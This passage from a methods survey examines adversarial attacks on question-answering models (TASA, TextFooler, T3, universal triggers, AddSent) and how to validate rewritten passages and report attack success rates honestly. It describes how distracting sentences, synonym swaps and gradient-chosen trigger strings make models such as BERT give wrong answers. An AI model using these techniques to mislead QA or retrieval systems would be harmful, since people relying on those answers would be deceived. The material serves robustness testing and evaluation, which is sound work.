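TASA's design makes such combinations likely. The synonyms replace the question's words in the answer sentence, while the distracting sentence keeps them, so the wrong sentence matches the question more closely. TASA also chooses the distracting sentence after rewording the passage, so the search can find one that works well with the new wording.

This could also make the test less valid. If a synonym is slightly inaccurate, even a careful reader may think the distracting sentence fits the question better.

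The fake answer also matters. When Cao and colleagues left the gold answer in the distracting sentence, F1 was 68.91 instead of 50.87. A model that copied its answer from that sentence would still have been right. The average word overlap between BERT's answers and the fake ones, measured by F1, rose from 15.08 on the original passages to 39.19 after the attack.

### Other kinds of competing text

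*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients to turn a statement based on the question into a stronger distraction. A network encodes the statement as a vector, and the attack adjusts the vector until the target model chooses an answer from the added text. A decoder then turns the vector back into words, following the grammatical structure of the original statement. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", the attack changed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" to "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". The strongest version lowered BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2. Starting from a random sentence lowered it only to 74.4, which again suggests that an added sentence is more distracting when it resembles the question.

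In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one string that would make a model give a chosen answer to every question of a given type. They fixed the answer and used gradients, averaged over many examples, to choose the words around it. The string for "where" questions surrounds "new york" with words such as "where" and "area". When placed in front of every passage, it made BiDAF answer exactly "new york" to 46.7% of those questions. When they cut each question down to just "where", the rate rose to 100%. This suggests that the trigger works by looking like the right type of answer, and that the rest of the question offers some protection.

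*AddAnsCtx*, a test from Liu and colleagues, repeats the answer sentence at the end of the passage without the answer. BERT's F1 fell from 88.4 to 74.4. For the phlogiston question, the added text left out "air" and began "did not play a role in phlogiston theory". BERT again answered "buoyancy", which doesn't appear in the added text. The repetition must therefore have changed the relative scores of the original spans, which the simple calculation holds fixed. Liu and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the wrong answers they examined were in the misleading text, and the others tended to be close to it.

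### Choosing this method for a test of confidence

Adding a sentence is a good way to test whether a model stays confident in intact evidence when nearby text resembles an answer. Systems that read several documents at once routinely face this situation. The method also avoids arguments about whether a synonym is accurate, because it leaves every original word in place.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) measures how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving a language model only that passage and recording how likely the model is to answer instead of abstaining. Passages that scored above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, when they appeared alongside the passage with the right answer.

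Adding a sentence is a poor way to test whether a model copes with rewording. A model might handle every synonym well and still prefer "Central Park" to the correct answer because it fails to notice that NBC isn't ABC. An added sentence tests for overstability, while a synonym tests for oversensitivity. When an attack uses both, as TASA does, a single drop in confidence doesn't show which weakness caused it.

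Running the rewording and the added sentence separately as well as together helps to separate the causes. With an extractive model, the tester can also calculate the gold answer's share of the probability that remains in the original passage:

P(a | q, c + s) / (1 − d)

With the distracting span at 3.5, this share is 0.35 / 0.42, or about 0.84, the same as before the attack, so the whole drop came from competition with the new sentence. If synonyms had also lowered the gold score to 2, the share would be 0.67, the confidence with synonyms alone. If the share changed without any edit to the original text, that would suggest an interaction like the one seen with AddAnsCtx.

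Some drops in confidence are justified because the added sentence is relevant evidence. For one training example, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh wrote "Some might argue it was 1887, though this is debated" after a passage that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889. A reader might still answer 1889, but with some doubt. A test for unjustified drops should add a sentence about something else, such as when a different tower was built.

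*Lost in the Noise* (2026) gave reasoning models up to ten distracting texts per question and found that the entropy of their output rose steadily with the number of texts. This means the models became less certain of what to write next, but entropy doesn't measure how much probability the correct answer lost.

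## Checking that the passage still supports the answer and reads naturally

A search that rewards lower confidence in the correct answer also rewards edits that damage the passage, so the tester has to check what each edit did to the text before counting it as a model failure. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) criticize papers on text attacks for defining and measuring success in different ways. They separately consider whether an edit preserves meaning, whether it is grammatical, how much text it changes, and whether a reader would suspect it. In a question-answering test, the tester also has to check that the gold answer is still correct.

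### Four properties that can come apart

- *Answer:* a person who reads only the new passage would still give the gold answer.
- *Meaning:* the passage makes the same claims as before.
- *Fluency:* the text is grammatical and reads easily.
- *Inconspicuousness:* a reader would not suspect that anyone had edited the text.

In the table below, the "open" example is invented. The other edits come from published examples of TextFooler, TASA and QA-Attack.

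| Edit | Question | Answer kept | Meaning kept | Fluent | Inconspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$1.2 billion stadium" → "$1.2 trillion stadium" | When did it open? | yes | no | yes | probably not |
| "Active immunity" → "Alive immunity" | How can active immunity be generated artificially? | yes | no | no | no |
| "Richard I of Normandy" → "William I of Normandy" | Who ruled Normandy? | no | no | yes | yes |
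| "The stadium opened in 2014" → "The stadium open in 2014" | When did it open? | yes | yes | no | perhaps, as a typo |

After the stadium edit, BERT answered "May 21, 2013" instead of "2014". This is a real model error, even though the passage now gives an absurd price. A check that required the meaning to stay the same would have rejected this example.

An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct answer, though this is rarer. Morris and colleagues imagine a task where text is labelled as Modern or Early Modern English, so replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label. The same could happen with a passage if the question asks what word somebody used.

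*Adaptive Distraction* (2025) had student evaluators judge separately whether 800 altered benchmark questions kept their original meaning and their original answer. The answer was preserved more often than the meaning on all four datasets, with rates of 91.0% and 87.0% on CommonsenseQA. The study edited questions rather than passages, but the gap shows why a single "validity" figure needs a definition.

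### Does the question still have an answer?

Cao and colleagues check the answer automatically with a RoBERTa classifier trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with added questions that the passage can't answer. If the classifier scores "no answer" above every span, TASA discards the rewrite.

This test can catch a rewrite that removes the evidence needed to answer the question, but it doesn't check which answer the passage supports. If a rewrite replaces "Richard I" with "William I", the passage still answers the question about Normandy's ruler, so the rewrite would probably pass.

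The classifier also makes mistakes, recognising only 81.8% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. For the other four datasets, Cao and colleagues trained similar classifiers, using randomly drawn questions as the unanswerable examples. These classifiers recognised more than 98% of the unanswerable questions, but a question on a different subject is much easier to reject than one whose passage has lost a single crucial word.

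A stricter check would have a second model answer the question from the rewritten passage and keep the rewrite only if that answer matches the gold answer. This would discard valid rewrites that both models get wrong, so the test would miss weaknesses the models share. The answerability classifier probably has some of the same bias, since RoBERTa is closely related to BERT.

### Similarity scores

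Many attacks use a sentence encoder to turn the original sentence and its rewrite into vectors, and accept the rewrite if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the encoder that TASA and TextFooler use. They replaced up to ten words in news texts with one kind of substitute at a time. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as little as true synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee suggest that encoders have not learned to distinguish sentences that share most of their words. If so, a passage with a swapped name will usually pass the similarity check too.

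Comparing individual words works better for antonyms. The word vectors described earlier, which were adjusted to move opposites apart, scored 0.98 at separating antonyms from correct synonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.627 at separating correct synonyms from synonyms of the wrong sense. Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", were also closer to the original word than real synonyms were, so raising the similarity threshold can produce more grammar errors instead of better synonyms.

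Replacement words often have the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS, an attack that in this case used WordNet synonyms, had replaced in news texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Software assigned the senses, so the exact shares are uncertain. "Alive immunity" also looks like a wrong-sense replacement.

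A sound measure can also fail if the attack applies it badly. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) noticed that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so the text can change a lot through small steps that each pass. When they compared every version with the original, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Cao and colleagues kept TextFooler's default settings when they adapted it to passages, so their version may have the same flaw.

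Overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or phrases that two texts share. If an edit replaces one word in a 137-word passage, 99.3% of the words stay the same, whether the new word is a perfect synonym or the name of the wrong king. But a faithful paraphrase scores badly. Li and colleagues cite high overlap as evidence that QA-Attack's passages remain coherent, but an attack that changes only about five words will almost always score high, whether or not the result is coherent.

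The 2024 preprint of QA-Attack also includes a similarity column in its comparison of text quality. All six values are identical to those in another table, where they measure how close the model's *answers* are to the reference answers, so they are not evidence that the passages kept their meaning.

### Perplexity and TASA's filter

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

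PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

TASA combines it with sentence similarity in a filter. For a reworded answer sentence s′ and the original sentence s, the score is

U = similarity(s′, s) − PPL(s′) / PPL(s)

and TASA keeps the rewrite if U is at least −2. Suppose "Anna Berg planned the old depot in 1902" has a similarity of 0.85 to the original sentence, and perplexity has risen from 60 to 90. These numbers are invented. Then U = 0.85 − 90/60 = −0.65, and the rewrite passes.

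The threshold is lenient. An unchanged sentence scores 1 − 1 = 0. A sentence with the same perplexity but a similarity of 0 to the original scores −1 and still passes. At a similarity of 0.9, perplexity can nearly triple before the filter rejects the sentence.

One strange word may not raise perplexity much either, because the formula averages over tokens. If a substitute is a thousand times less probable than the original word and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a ten-token sentence roughly doubles (1000^(1/10) ≈ 2), while that of a thirty-token sentence rises by only about 26%. Both sentences would pass at a similarity of 0.9.

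When Cao and colleagues turned off the filter, the average perplexity of the rewritten SQuAD passages rose from 41.15 to 44.46. Grammar errors rose from 2.98 to 3.36 per 100 tokens, and BERT's F1 fell slightly, from 50.87 to 49.18. The filter therefore helps somewhat, but one of the published examples still has "Alive immunity" in an answer sentence.

Another of those examples turns "sports channels" into "gambols epithelial ducts". That phrase is outside the answer sentence, where TASA as described makes no such edits and the filter would not check for them. TASA doesn't check the distracting sentences either, and they can be just as odd. One reads "Active irradiation can also be generated artificially, through sword - cut", and BERT answered "sword - cut".

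A rewritten passage can have low perplexity and no longer support the correct answer, because a false statement can be as predictable as a true one. A language model may also assign a higher probability to a common wrong word than to a rare correct one.

### Counting grammar errors

Most of these studies count errors with LanguageTool, a free rule-based grammar checker. Morris and colleagues found that it reported more errors in the rewrite than in the original for half of the reviews TextFooler edited. LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts that it had found no errors in and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

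Readers also notice more errors than LanguageTool does. In the survey reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), participants thought that 40.6% of rewrites contained errors absent from the originals, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. A low LanguageTool error count is therefore weak evidence that a passage is grammatical, and it doesn't show whether the passage still supports the answer.

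### A fluent rewrite with different facts

The QA-Attack paper presents the "William I" edit as a successful attack. The question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" In the original passage, the Normans formed the duchy by treaty with the French crown, and it became a formidable principality under Richard I. In the edited passage, it became one under William I, and the model's answer changed from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy".

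The new answer, William, is probably right for the new passage, since a person who had read only that version would most likely give the same answer. The model's original answer, the crown, is doubtful because the original passage presents the crown as a party to the treaty and, at most, as Normandy's overlord. The natural answer there is Richard I, so the attack may have replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

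None of the automatic checks is likely to catch this change. The question still has an answer, the sentence is grammatical, nearly all the words are the same, and one king's name is about as predictable as another's. BERT suggested "William" because it fits the sentence, which also makes the change hard to notice.

The same rewrite has the Normans "invade" the Kingdom of Sicily instead of "found" it, and turns the Battle of Hastings into a siege. These edits introduce historical errors but don't affect the answer to the question about Normandy. If the question had been "Who founded the Kingdom of Sicily?", the first edit would have removed the evidence. Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on the question, so a tester has to check a rewritten passage separately for each question.

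QA-Attack's other published example is more convincing. The question is whether the film *The Strangers* was based on a true story. The attack changed "inspired by real-life events" to "influenced by real-life incidents", and the model switched from yes to no. Most readers would presumably still say yes. Another edit changed a fact by moving a series of break-ins from the director's neighbourhood to his home, but the passage still supports the same answer.

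A simple precaution would be to forbid changes to names, numbers, dates, negations and words such as "always". This would have blocked the "William I" edit, but not the "invaded" edit. It would also have blocked the valid "trillion" edit, so the tester would report fewer false failures but miss some real ones.

### Asking people for the answer

Cao and colleagues had 63 non-expert annotators judge 150 sets of passages. Each set contained rewrites of the same SQuAD example by TASA, TextFooler and T3, the attack that adds a machine-generated sentence. The annotators saw the question and the gold answer, and marked the answer as true, false or unanswerable for each passage. They also ranked the three passages by fluency and grammar.

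| | TASA | TextFooler | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer still correct | 79.1% ± 4.7 | 79.9% ± 4.5 | 85.9% ± 3.3 |
| Average quality rank (1 is best) | 1.83 | 1.52 | 2.64 |

T3 adds sentences without changing the original words, but annotators still rejected the gold answer in 14.1% of its passages. Some of the added sentences may have made the answer ambiguous. But many are close to gibberish, so annotators might have rejected some of these answers even on the original passages. The forms included no unedited passages, so we can't tell how often that would have happened.

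The sample question on the form, "When did Luther and his wife live?", supports this suspicion. The answer offered is "The Black Cloister", a former monastery, which a careful annotator would mark false for any version of the passage. Such errors make the attacks look less valid than they are. Showing people the answer probably has the opposite effect, because accepting a suggested answer is easier than finding it unaided, so the net bias is unclear.

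Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers copy an answer from each passage and scored the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 on those altered by AddOneSent and 79.5 on those altered by AddSent.

The large drop on AddSent comes mainly from the scoring, which takes the worst result from up to five versions for people as well as for models. As a rough illustration, suppose a group of three workers has a 92.6% chance of answering correctly. If five groups independently answered the same *unedited* question, all of them would be right only 0.926⁵ ≈ 68% of the time, so taking the worst of five answers would lower the score from about 93 to 68 without any distracting sentence. The real effect is smaller, because many questions have fewer than five versions and different groups tend to fail on the same hard questions.

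A model with no randomness gives the same answer every time it reads the same passage, so this effect doesn't lower its score. AddOneSent uses only one version per question, so its 3.4-point loss is the better estimate of how much the added sentences confuse people. The errors people made on AddSent support this. When they went from right to wrong, only 27.3% of their new answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models.

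Jia and Liang also read 100 AddSent passages on which the BiDAF ensemble had failed. They found seven minor grammar errors and one sentence that could count as an answer to the question, because the method had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Distracting sentences that people have checked therefore preserve the answer much more reliably than the synonym edits in TASA's study.

### What readers notice

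Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-replacement attacks for validity and naturalness, using 378 participants and reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first read original and rewritten reviews in shuffled order, labelling each one positive or negative and judging whether a computer had altered it.

| Text | Source of replacements | People gave the correct label | People suspected alteration |
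|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | adjusted word vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | various | 71.9% | 60.3% |

People found BAE's rewrites less suspicious than TextFooler's, but labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. TextFooler's rewrites look odd but usually keep their original label. A tester who chose BAE for its natural-looking text would therefore have picked one of the least valid attacks.

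Changing more words made people more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the right label. One badly chosen word can reverse a review's meaning, so limiting the number of edits does not guarantee that the original label still applies.

The study's conclusion about grammar is less secure. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people found more errors in texts they took for originals, and conclude that errors don't explain suspicion. But the form asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules. If the "yes" and "no" in their table are answers to that question, people suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical texts and 44.6% of the grammatical ones, as one would expect.

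Edits may be harder to spot in longer texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Human evaluators had difficulty finding synonym substitutions even when they knew the paper had been altered. SQuAD passages are closer in length to the short reviews than to scientific papers.

How natural the rewritten passage must sound depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who edits a public web page needs the change to go unnoticed. An evaluator testing whether a model understands synonyms can tolerate an awkward sentence if readers still understand it and reach the gold answer.

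### What survives stricter checks

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find the thresholds at which people agree, on average, that the meaning is the same: 0.90 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, both much stricter than TextFooler's own. With those thresholds and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rates against BERT on five classification datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising success rates back to 53–87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

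Some of the surviving examples are very small edits, such as changing "film" to "films", which made BERT classify a negative review as positive. Chiang and Lee found that many of the others are ungrammatical changes of verb form, as they would expect from a strict similarity threshold and a checker that misses verb errors. The "films" example is still a real failure, since no reader would think the edit made the review positive.

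Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion by having crowdworkers judge individual replacements. The workers saw text fragments with the changed word highlighted and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). If a fraction *v* of replacements is valid and an attack makes *i* of them, the chance that all are valid is about vⁱ. With v = 0.24, that is 5.8% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks preserve the meaning.

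This need not contradict the 85.9% of TextFooler's rewrites that people labelled correctly in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, because the two figures measure different properties. Hauser and colleagues require every replacement to keep the original meaning, and the "trillion" edit would fail that test. Dyrmishi and colleagues require only that the reader reach the same verdict, which is closer to keeping the gold answer. Their survey is still an imperfect guide to passages, because a review often expresses its verdict several times, whereas a passage may state the answer only once.

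Stricter thresholds also discard good edits. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some replacements well below the limits set by Morris and colleagues. The low success rates after filtering therefore show that most of the original successes depended on lenient checks, but they don't establish exactly how many valid attacks exist. These re-examinations all used classifiers, so none gives the corresponding figure for passages.

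### A protocol for human checks

The strengths and faults of these studies suggest the following procedure for passages:

1. Mix rewritten passages with unedited ones, and don't tell annotators which are which. Show each person only one version of a given passage.
2. Ask for the answer first, without showing the gold answer. Wu and colleagues had annotators select the shortest span that answers the question, or leave it blank if the passage doesn't contain an answer.
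3. Then ask whether the passage looks edited and, if so, which words.
4. Only after that, show the original and the rewrite together with the changes highlighted. Ask whether the changes preserve the meaning and whether they introduce errors.
5. Have two people judge every passage and a third settle disagreements.
6. Draw a separate sample from the attacks that succeeded.

The wording of the question about meaning matters. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes if only a few words differ. When Hauser and colleagues ran a trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an example to the instructions and included test pairs with obvious answers to identify careless workers.

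The unedited passages provide the baseline. If people find the gold answer in 90% of unedited passages and 80% of rewrites, the edits probably account for only about ten of the twenty percentage points of failures on the rewrites. Similarly, the 60.3% of rewrites that looked altered to readers in the survey should be compared with the 21.4% of unedited texts that also looked altered to them.

Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when most edits are valid. Suppose each of two annotators accepts 90% of rewrites. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

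κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 90% of cases but would agree on 82% by chance, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44, which is much less impressive than "90% agreement".

Annotators should check a separate sample of successful attacks, because a search for rewrites that fool the model tends to select invalid ones. For example, if 800 of 1,000 rewrites preserve the answer, and the model changes its answer on 150 of those and on 150 of the 200 invalid ones, then only half of the 300 apparent successes are valid, even though 80% of all rewrites are. In a test based on confidence, the sample should come from the rewrites that lower confidence most, and annotators should also look for added expressions of doubt that would justify the drop.

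A language model can screen more rewrites than people have time to read. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two human annotators on 150 examples. The kappas were 0.680 and 0.639 for whether an edit had preserved the meaning, and 0.799 and 0.860 for whether the attacked model had hallucinated, so bad edits were apparently harder to recognise than bad answers. A tester who relies on an automatic judge should still have people read a sample of the rewrites it accepts, especially those that changed the target model's answer.

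## Measuring and reporting success

After people have judged which rewrites are valid, the tester can report the same results using measures that give very different numbers. Morris and colleagues distinguish two that are easy to confuse. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs for which the attack finds a successful adversarial example. *After-attack accuracy* is the model's accuracy once all the successful edits are in place. An after-attack accuracy of 40% could mean that the attack was strong or that the model was inaccurate to begin with.

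### What each measure captures

A test of passage rewriting can report several results:

- *EM and F1 after the edit*: how well the model answers from the rewritten passages, including questions that it got wrong from the start
- *flip rate*: the share of initially correct answers that become wrong
- *mean and median confidence drop*: the average drop, and the drop for the middle question when the tester sorts them by size
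- *share with any drop*: how often confidence falls at all
- *share past a threshold*: how often confidence falls by at least a set amount, such as the 0.2 at which TASA's search can stop

The confidence measures can disagree. Here are two invented attacks with the same mean drop:

| | Every confidence falls by 0.15 | A fifth fall by 0.75, the rest stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | 0.15 | 0.15 |
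| Median drop | 0.15 | 0 |
| Share with any drop | 100% | 20% |
| Share with a drop of at least 0.2 | 0% | 20% |

None of these figures gives the flip rate, which depends on how far ahead the gold answer was before the edit. A threshold also excludes some questions in advance, because if the model's confidence starts at 0.15, it cannot fall by 0.2.

### Why "any drop" is a weak criterion

Counting every drop in confidence as a success makes almost any attack look effective. Suppose harmless edits are equally likely to raise or lower a model's confidence. A search that tries ten independent edits and keeps the one that lowers confidence most will find a drop with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. More attempts also produce a larger drop on average. If the random shifts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest drop averages about 0.03 among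 ten edits and 0.05 among a hundred.

Added sentences meet the criterion even more easily, because new text can take probability away from the correct answer. For example, adding a sentence about train timetables to a passage about rain would usually count as a success.

Tamber and colleagues inserted random, unrelated sentences into relevant passages and counted a success whenever a model then rated the passage as more relevant. This happened 31.2% of the time for a retrieval model and 21.1% for a re-ranking model, without any search for an effective sentence. Those percentages don't carry over to confidence drops in question answering, but they show that a success rate needs a baseline if it counts any change in the intended direction, as TPARAG's 100% rate does.

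### Baselines with random edits

A random baseline shows how much of the drop in confidence comes from the attack's choices. It should change as many words as the attack does, in the same part of the passage, draw replacements from the same source, and apply the same quality checks.

One baseline makes a single random edit to each passage, which measures how fragile the model is under ordinary rewording. Another tries random edits up to the attack's query limit and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer the most. If the attack does no better than this second baseline, its word ranking and search provide no benefit beyond the extra attempts.

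Jia and Liang's AddOneSent is nearly a single-edit baseline for added sentences. The closest equivalent for TASA is the run with keywords in random order, which did almost as much damage as the full attack. But that run still searched for the most damaging synonyms, so it doesn't show how random synonyms would affect BERT.

The tester can also use random edits to set a threshold, such as the drop in confidence that only 5% of them exceed. If the attack keeps the best of many candidates, the tester should set the threshold using the best of equally many random edits. For a language model that samples its answers, the tester should also run the unedited passages twice, because some answers will change without any edit.

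### Success rates for one set of 1,000 questions

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions. The model first answers 800 correctly, and 400 of these answers flip, a rate of 50%.

Suppose also that the attack produces a rewrite for only 700 of the 800 questions the model initially answered correctly and 150 of the 200 it got wrong. Of the initially wrong answers, 20 become right. The model now answers 800 − 400 + 20 = 420 questions correctly, so its accuracy has fallen by 38 percentage points, even though the 400 correct answers it lost amount to 40 points.

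The same 400 flips can give any of these success rates:

| Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 40.0% |
| All 850 rewrites | 47.1% |
| The 800 initially correct questions | 50.0% |
| The 700 initially correct questions with a rewrite | 57.1% |
| Only the 400 rewrites that caused a flip | 100% |

The 50% rate is the most useful single figure. It excludes questions the model answered incorrectly before the attack, and it counts a missing rewrite as a failed attack. The 57.1% rate covers only the passages that were rewritten, so a method that rewrites a few easy passages could score very highly on it.

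### Correcting for invalid rewrites

A flip is evidence against the model only if the rewrite preserves the answer. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate for text classifiers, which counts only the successes that readers would accept as having the same meaning. For passages, the condition is that readers would still give the gold answer:

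corrected rate = flip rate × share of flips with a valid rewrite

If 79% of the 400 flips have valid rewrites, 316 remain and the corrected rate is 316/800 = 39.5%.

Validity has to be measured on the rewrites that changed the model's answer. Cao and colleagues' validity figure of 79.1% comes from a random sample of TASA's rewrites, whether or not they changed BERT's answer. Validity is probably lower among those that did, because a rewrite that destroys the evidence is more likely to change the answer.

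In the invented test, suppose 79% of the 700 rewrites of initially correct questions are valid, which leaves 147 invalid. If 120 of the invalid rewrites cause a flip, 280 of the 400 flips (70%) are valid, and the corrected rate is 35%. In the worst case, all 147 cause a flip, which leaves 253 valid flips and a rate of 31.6%. The overall validity rate alone doesn't determine where the true rate lies between 31.6% and 50%.

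The attack found a genuine error on 35% of the questions the model initially answered correctly. When the model received a valid rewrite, it failed 50.6% of the time (280 valid flips out of 553 valid rewrites). Both figures could understate the model's weakness, because the search may have stopped at an invalid rewrite when a valid one would also have worked.

Human checks usually cover only a sample, so the correction is uncertain. If annotators check 100 of the flips and accept 79, the 95% interval for validity is roughly 71% to 87%. The corrected rate is then between about 35.5% and 43.5%, a range too wide to distinguish many competing attacks. A tester who reports confidence drops should likewise average them over valid rewrites and also give the uncorrected average.

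### Attacks that skip some questions

Cao and colleagues average each attack's results over the examples it managed to rewrite. On SQuAD with BERT, TASA rewrote 9,559 of the 10,570 examples, T3 rewrote 9,622 and TextFooler rewrote 7,919. These counts include unsuccessful rewrites, which did not change the answer.

The differences matter most on NewsQA, where TASA rewrote only 2,860 of 4,212 examples. The last column below estimates F1 on the full set, assuming that BERT scores its original average of 65.57 on the examples that TASA did not rewrite.

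| Attack on NewsQA | Examples rewritten | BERT's F1 on those | Estimated F1 on all 4,212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASA | 2,860 | 53.46 | 57.3 |
| T3 | 3,865 | 53.49 | 54.5 |
| TextFooler | 3,727 | 58.34 | 59.2 |

TASA and T3 are level on the published figures, but when scores are calculated over the whole dataset, T3 lowers the score by about three points more because it applies to more questions. On SQuAD, calculating over the whole dataset raises the score under TASA only from 50.87 to 54.4 and under TextFooler from 78.18 to 80.7, so TASA still has a clear lead over TextFooler.

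Leaving out passages that can't be successfully rewritten could bias the average, since they may be easier or harder than the rest. Jia and Liang avoid this by keeping all 1,000 sampled questions in the average. When AddSent can't produce a usable sentence, it returns the original example.

### The same attacks in two papers

Both Cao and colleagues and Li and colleagues attacked BERT on SQuAD 1.1 with TASA, TextFooler and T3. BERT's F1 before the attacks was almost the same, 88.23 in one paper and 88.5 in the other. Afterwards it was not:

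| Attack | F1, Cao and colleagues | F1, Li and colleagues | EM, Cao and colleagues | EM, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASA | 50.87 | 15.27 | 40.06 | 34.33 |
| TextFooler | 78.18 | 23.04 | 67.18 | 37.28 |
| T3 | 78.86 | 8.79 | 71.63 | 16.11 |

Cao and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the suspicion that Li and colleagues averaged F1 over successful attacks only. Removing the exact matches, which each have an F1 of 100, from the TASA result leaves an average F1 of (50.87 − 40.06) / (1 − 0.4006) = 18.0 on the remaining examples. The same calculation gives 33.5 for TextFooler and 25.5 for T3. Averaging over successful attacks only could therefore account for most of the gap in F1.

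Averaging only over answers that had become wrong can't explain the exact-match (EM) scores. EM would then be at or near zero, but Li and colleagues report 34.33 for TASA. No other choice of examples can explain the scores either, because EM is higher than F1 in all three rows.

The F1 and EM columns may have been swapped. The main comparison in the journal version lists 6.42 as QA-Attack's F1 against BERT, while a later table lists the same figure as its EM. Swapping the columns back would fix the impossible result of EM exceeding F1 for these three attacks, but TASA's F1 would then be 34.33 and TextFooler's 37.28, still far below Cao and colleagues' results. It would also make EM exceed F1 elsewhere, for example in TASA's scores against T5.

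The two versions of TextFooler may also differ. Cao and colleagues barred it from changing the words of the gold answer. Li and colleagues say their version processes only the passage, with the questions removed, and they don't mention protecting the answer. If the attack could change the answer "gravity" to "gravitation" in the passage, a model that copied the new word would score zero without having misread anything. This wouldn't explain the gap for TASA, which is designed to leave the answer unchanged.

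Li and colleagues don't state how many questions they attacked or how they count failed attacks in their averages, so readers can't tell from the published text which explanation is right. Running both sets of code on the same questions could show which one is.

Until someone does, results from the two papers shouldn't be ranked together. QA-Attack, with an F1 of 6.42, looks far stronger than TASA, with 50.87, but TASA scores 15.27 under Li and colleagues' procedure. The order of the older attacks also changes, with T3 the weakest of the three in Cao and colleagues' experiment and the strongest in Li and colleagues'. Comparisons within each paper are safer, provided each team treated every attack alike.

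### Query budgets

An attack's success rate depends on how many steps it is allowed. Tamber and colleagues attacked a passage retriever with simple edits, such as swapping characters and repeating words, and counted a success when an irrelevant passage ranked first. With up to 512 steps, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against the ordinary model and 94.8% against one trained on similar edits. The training lowered the success rate only slightly, but it raised the average number of steps from 62.7 to 161.

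Tamber and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different strength of training and a search limited to 128 steps of 64 candidates, a sixteenth of the larger budget. The gap in success rates between the trained and untrained models widened, so the trained model looked much safer.

An attack's success rate depends on how many queries it is allowed, so reporting the rate at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, shows how quickly the attack succeeds. The average number of queries needs a note on how failed attacks were counted. Tamber and colleagues record a failed attack as 512 steps, which understates how many steps a success would have taken. Excluding failures would understate it more.

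The query count should include queries used to rank words and to test replacements. It should also separate calls to the target model from calls to other models, because an attack that makes few queries to the target may still run a paraphraser or an answerability classifier hundreds of times.

### The size of the edit

Loosening the limits on edits usually raises the success rate but lowers validity. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), relaxing the limits on word distance or fluency let the rival attacks succeed more often but made their rewrites less valid. The paper's own attack succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of IMDB film reviews. In a human evaluation on shorter reviews, rewrites from every attack tested kept their original label significantly less often than unedited text did.

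Testers usually measure the size of an attack by its modification rate, the percentage of words it changes. The rate depends heavily on whether they divide by the length of the whole passage or of the answer sentence alone. Three changed words are about 2% of an average SQuAD passage but 15% of a 20-word answer sentence. An attack can therefore have a low modification rate for the passage while changing much of the answer sentence.

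A report should give the number of words changed as well as the percentage. Li and colleagues report a modification rate of 7.24% for their attack on T5, which is about ten tokens in a 137-token passage, but they say the attack typically changes five. Short passages might raise the average percentage, but a count would make clear how many words were changed.

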